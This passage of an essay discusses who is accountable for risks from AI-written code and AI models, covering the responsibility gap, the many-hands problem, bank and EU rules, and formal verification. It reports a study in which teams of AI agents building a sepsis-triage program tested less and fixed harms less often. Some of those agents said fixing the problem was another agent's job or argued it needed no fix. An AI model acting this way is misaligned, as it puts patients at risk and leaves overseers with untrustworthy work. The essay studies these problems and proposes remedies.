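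"Meaningless" may be too strong, since developers who merge a change probably know more about it, on average, than colleagues who never saw it. Wheeler has no new data but makes a testable prediction that some projects with a good truck factor will have developers who cannot explain the code, and that these projects will have trouble resolving failures that the truck factor did not predict. The tobacco factories' managers did not have this problem, because they always knew which mechanics understood the machines.

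Companies also tend to assign responsibility to people who don't work closely with the code. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, cites a survey by the software company CloudBees. When AI-written code causes a failure, 46% of organizations hold the chief technology officer or the vice-president of engineering accountable, and only 7% hold the developer who released the change accountable. An executive has authority and a reason to care, but is unlikely to have read the code.

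Developers may be willing to take responsibility themselves. *It Is Not My Code Anymore* (Seo, Deldari and Mentis, 2026) describes a study of 30 participants, who felt less ownership of code as AI contributed more of it. Their willingness to be accountable for the code changed much less. This is encouraging, but accepting responsibility for code they don't understand does not help developers find its faults.

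### The responsibility gap and the problem of many hands

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, noted that people traditionally hold a machine's manufacturer or operator responsible for what it does. He argued that this stops being fair when the machine learns, because the manufacturer and operator then cannot, in principle, predict its behaviour. Society would have to either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept that in some cases nobody is responsible for the harm they cause.

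The problem of many hands, which Dennis Thompson described in 1980, arises when so many people contribute to an outcome that it is hard to hold any one of them responsible for it. It does not depend on learning machines and can occur even if every part of a system is perfectly predictable. Matthias's gap, by contrast, could arise with a single inventor working alone.

Amazon said that in a 2026 outage on its shopping site, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. The engineer who trusted the tool, the people who supplied it and the people who let the wiki go out of date all contributed to the failure. Amazon instead blamed systems that allowed the engineer's mistake to spread further than it should have.

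The company denied that AI-written code had caused any of the outages. But Fortune (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that an internal document at first listed AI-assisted changes as a factor in a pattern of incidents, and that the reference was gone before the meeting to discuss them. So people can disagree about who owns a risk even after it has caused harm and experts have investigated.

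The divided knowledge that Gogoll describes is one reason nobody in such a group acts. He also cites research by Widder and Nafus, who found that engineers working on one module of a system tend to think another team is responsible for harm. Even an engineer who sees a problem may have trouble persuading others. Colleagues trust her on how the code works but may discount her opinion on whom it will hurt, because they regard that as someone else's field.

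Many people reject Matthias's conclusion. Someone who lets a large, half-trained dog loose in a playground cannot predict which child it will knock over, but is still responsible if it knocks one over. Similarly, a hospital may be unable to predict which patient a model will be wrong about, but it knows the model will sometimes be wrong. It chose to use the model, and could have tested it for longer or kept a doctor's independent check. Matthias may be right that society will not give up learning machines, but a particular hospital can usually do without a particular model. The law can also make people pay for harm they could not have predicted, as it often does with manufacturers of defective products.

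This reply seems right about most existing systems. It is weaker when nobody had reason to expect that kind of failure, or when an employee had no say in whether to use the model. It is also mainly about who should answer for harm afterwards. A hospital director may be fully responsible for a sepsis model and still not find out for six months that it has stopped working.

### What happened when AI agents worked in teams

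Responsibility can also get lost among AI agents. *AI Organizations Are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found in 12 tasks that teams of agents met business goals better than single agents but acted less safely and ethically. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) then examined why.

In one task, agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. They had 400 patient records to work with, and the researchers tested the program on 100 other patients, 28 of whom had sepsis. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and missing a case was fatal. The instructions set a safety goal of catching at least 95% of cases and a business goal of spending no more than $1,000 per patient on average.

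No program could meet both goals, so the agents had to choose which to favour. Discharging all 100 patients would cost $50,000, and each treatment adds $3,500. The $100,000 budget pays for only 14 treatments, enough to catch at most half of the cases. To catch 95%, a program has to treat at least 27 patients, which raises the average cost across all 100 patients to $1,445.

Srinivasan and colleagues compared one agent working alone with a team of nine agents running on the same model. In the team, a project manager gave each of eight coders one part of the work, and the coders could not message each other. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's programs than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 or less for the remaining two.

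In a second task, agents built a news article recommender and had to choose between avoiding misinformation and attracting views. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the others ranged from 12 to 17. A developer therefore cannot assume that a more capable model will work more safely in a team, or that good results on one task will carry over to another.

The researchers suspected diffusion of responsibility, in which people do less about a problem because others could also deal with it. For each run, they had another model read the agents' records and report, with a quotation to support each finding, whether any agent had tested the whole program on real data, whether any had discovered that it was harming patients, and whether any had tried to fix this. Agents in teams tested less, discovered less harm and were less likely to fix what they found. Some said that fixing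 the problem was another agent's job, or argued that it did not need fixing.

Across the five models, single agents caught 24.1 percentage points more of the sepsis cases than teams did. When the researchers adjusted for testing, discovery and fixing, the difference shrank to 3.9 points, so these behaviours accounted for 84% of the gap. In the news task they accounted for only 16%, which could have been chance. The 84% doesn't prove that the behaviours caused the gap, because the researchers did not assign them at random. A careful team might have tested more and also written a better program for other reasons.

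The researchers then changed how the teams worked. The table shows how many points safer each arrangement was than the original team:

| Arrangement | Sepsis task | News task |
|---|---|---|
| Group chat for the whole team | 12.5 | 4.3 |
| One coder named as safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 |
| Safety document written by the manager | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| Safety lead and safety document | 31.8 | 8.5 |
| A single agent instead of a team | 24.1 | 12.4 |

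The safety lead could change any file, including other coders' work. Combining the lead with the document was the most reliable remedy, although in the news task it did not quite match a single agent. The document did not make the coders test more, so it seems to have worked by making them more cautious. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when they were told to look for safety problems. Telling every coder that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system did not reliably help either.

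All the agents in a team ran on the same model, so the teams did worse because of how the researchers had divided the work, not because some members were less conscientious. This makes the experiment a cleaner test of organization than most studies of people, but it covered only Anthropic's models and a few invented tasks. The safety lead also had advantages that a hospital manager with the same title might lack. It could run the whole program, see the results and rewrite anything that was wrong, and it had no other department to persuade.

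### A loss that appears in no budget

An organization may tolerate an unowned risk because it is much harder to see than a worker's leverage, even when both cost the same. Suppose a mechanic uses his leverage to get concessions that cost the factory 1,000 every month. The manager knows who receives them. If she spends 6,000 to train a second repairer and the mechanic then settles for 200 a month, the factory recovers the money in seven and a half months.

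Now suppose the factory relies on a model instead, and each month there is a 2% chance that an undetected error will cost 50,000. The average cost is the same:

0.02 × 50,000 = 1,000 a month

But nobody receives this money, and in most months the factory loses nothing. The chance of getting through a year without a loss is 0.98¹², or about 78%, and over three years it is 0.98³⁶, or about 48%. A manager who stays for three years therefore has almost an even chance of leaving before anything goes wrong, and may honestly report that the model saved the factory 1,000 a month.

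Past experience is a poor guide to such a risk. Even if the monthly chance of a loss were 22%, about one factory in twenty would get through a year without one. So the manager can't tell from one loss-free year whether the true chance is 2%, zero or much higher.

Suppose checking the model costs 400 a month and would prevent three-quarters of the losses, saving 750 a month on average. The checks are then worth doing. But if the manager's department pays for them and another department would bear the loss, they only make her budget look worse. If the loss falls on customers who will never trace it to the model, the factory as a whole has no financial reason to check.

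The manager cannot negotiate the risk down, because nobody is demanding the 1,000. She could try to insure against it. A premium of, say, 1,200 a month would appear in the budget, and the insurer would have a reason to ask how the factory checks its model. But an insurer needs to estimate how likely a loss is, and there may be little evidence for a new and opaque model.

### Giving the risk an owner

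Most of these risks could have an owner, because somebody has the authority to appoint one. One person interviewed by Owens and colleagues wanted hospitals to treat AI as they treat laboratory tests. US rules require a certified hospital laboratory to have a director, who can delegate work but must document how the laboratory checks its tests, even those that worked well elsewhere. Inspections give the director a reason to take the job seriously. A director of AI would have a harder job, though, because the models would be spread across departments she does not run.

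Banks have had a similar system for years. In 2011, the Federal Reserve and another US bank regulator issued guidance that banks should keep an inventory of their models and make the business units that use them responsible for the risks. The guidance also said that people who did not build a model should check its reasoning, monitor it in use, and compare its predictions with what happened later. This applied to purchased models too. The regulators wrote that challenging a model effectively depends on competence, influence and incentives, which are close to the knowledge, authority and reason to act that owning a risk requires.

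Validators can compare predictions with results without understanding the model, as the Dutch probation services could have done. But this works less well when results take years, as with mortgages, or never arrive, as with applicants the bank turned down. The guidance is also designed mainly to protect the bank. Someone wrongly refused a loan may suffer a loss that does not appear in the bank's figures.

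Assigning a duty does not ensure that anyone performs it. In the CloudBees survey, 93% of organizations had a formal process for reviewing and releasing AI-written code, but only 56% said they always enforced it.

The EU's AI Act divides duties between the companies that provide AI systems and the organizations that use them. For high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit, the provider must keep monitoring the system's performance after selling it. The organization using it must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and tell the provider about serious incidents. These duties would help when nobody is watching a model, because each side has to pass on what it learns. But requiring oversight does not make an opaque system understandable, and many systems are not high-risk under the Act. The duties were due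 to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, in most cases until as late as December 2027.

Liability could give developers a reason to look for problems while leaving the method up to them. In the United States, a 2026 discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. It had not become law by early December. Under a rule like this, developers could have to cover losses that now fall on third parties, so they might pay for checks to prevent them.

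That would work only if victims could discover that a model had harmed them and prove it. A legal expert told Owens and colleagues that it is often hard to know whether a patient did badly because of a doctor's mistake or because he was already ill, and that an opaque model makes this harder. Anita Srinivasan (2026), writing for a law journal's blog, argues that the rules now being developed assume that an agent works alone. But one company's agent may pass parts of a job to agents from several other companies. Unless the rules cover such chains, courts may face the problem of many hands again.

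Formal verification takes a different approach and tries to remove part of the risk. It uses mathematical proof to show that a program has a stated property for every possible input, whereas a test covers only the inputs that somebody tries. Suppose an AI agent writes a long program to control a factory machine, and its last step is:

speed = min(requested speed, 100)

The factory wants to be sure that the speed never exceeds 100. If the requested speed is 100 or less, the program uses it. If it is more than 100, the program uses 100. The limit holds in both cases, and there are no others, so the property is true for every request as long as nothing later in the program changes the speed. A real proof also has to rule out such changes and may run to thousands of steps, but another program can check each one. The factory's engineers have to understand the property and trust the checker, but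 they don't have to read the rest of the code.

Such proofs used to take too much work for most software. Researchers spent about 20 person-years verifying seL4, an operating system core with fewer than 10,000 lines of code. AI models can now write many proofs much faster, so verification could become a practical way to rely on AI-written code that nobody has read in full. Some programmers in the review by Tavantzis and colleagues already use a weaker version of this approach. They write down what the code should do and use automated checks to see whether it does.

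A proof covers only the properties someone thought to state. A proof that the machine never exceeds 100 doesn't show that it is safe at 80. Proofs also rest on assumptions, such as that the hardware works as its makers describe. Many of the most important claims about a trained model are not purely mathematical. Nobody can prove that a sepsis model will stay accurate after the laboratory buys a new analyser, because that depends on future patients and equipment. A hospital could get a proof that its software will send a warning whenever the model's inputs drift outside a set range, but it would still have to choose the range and give someone the time and authority to respond.
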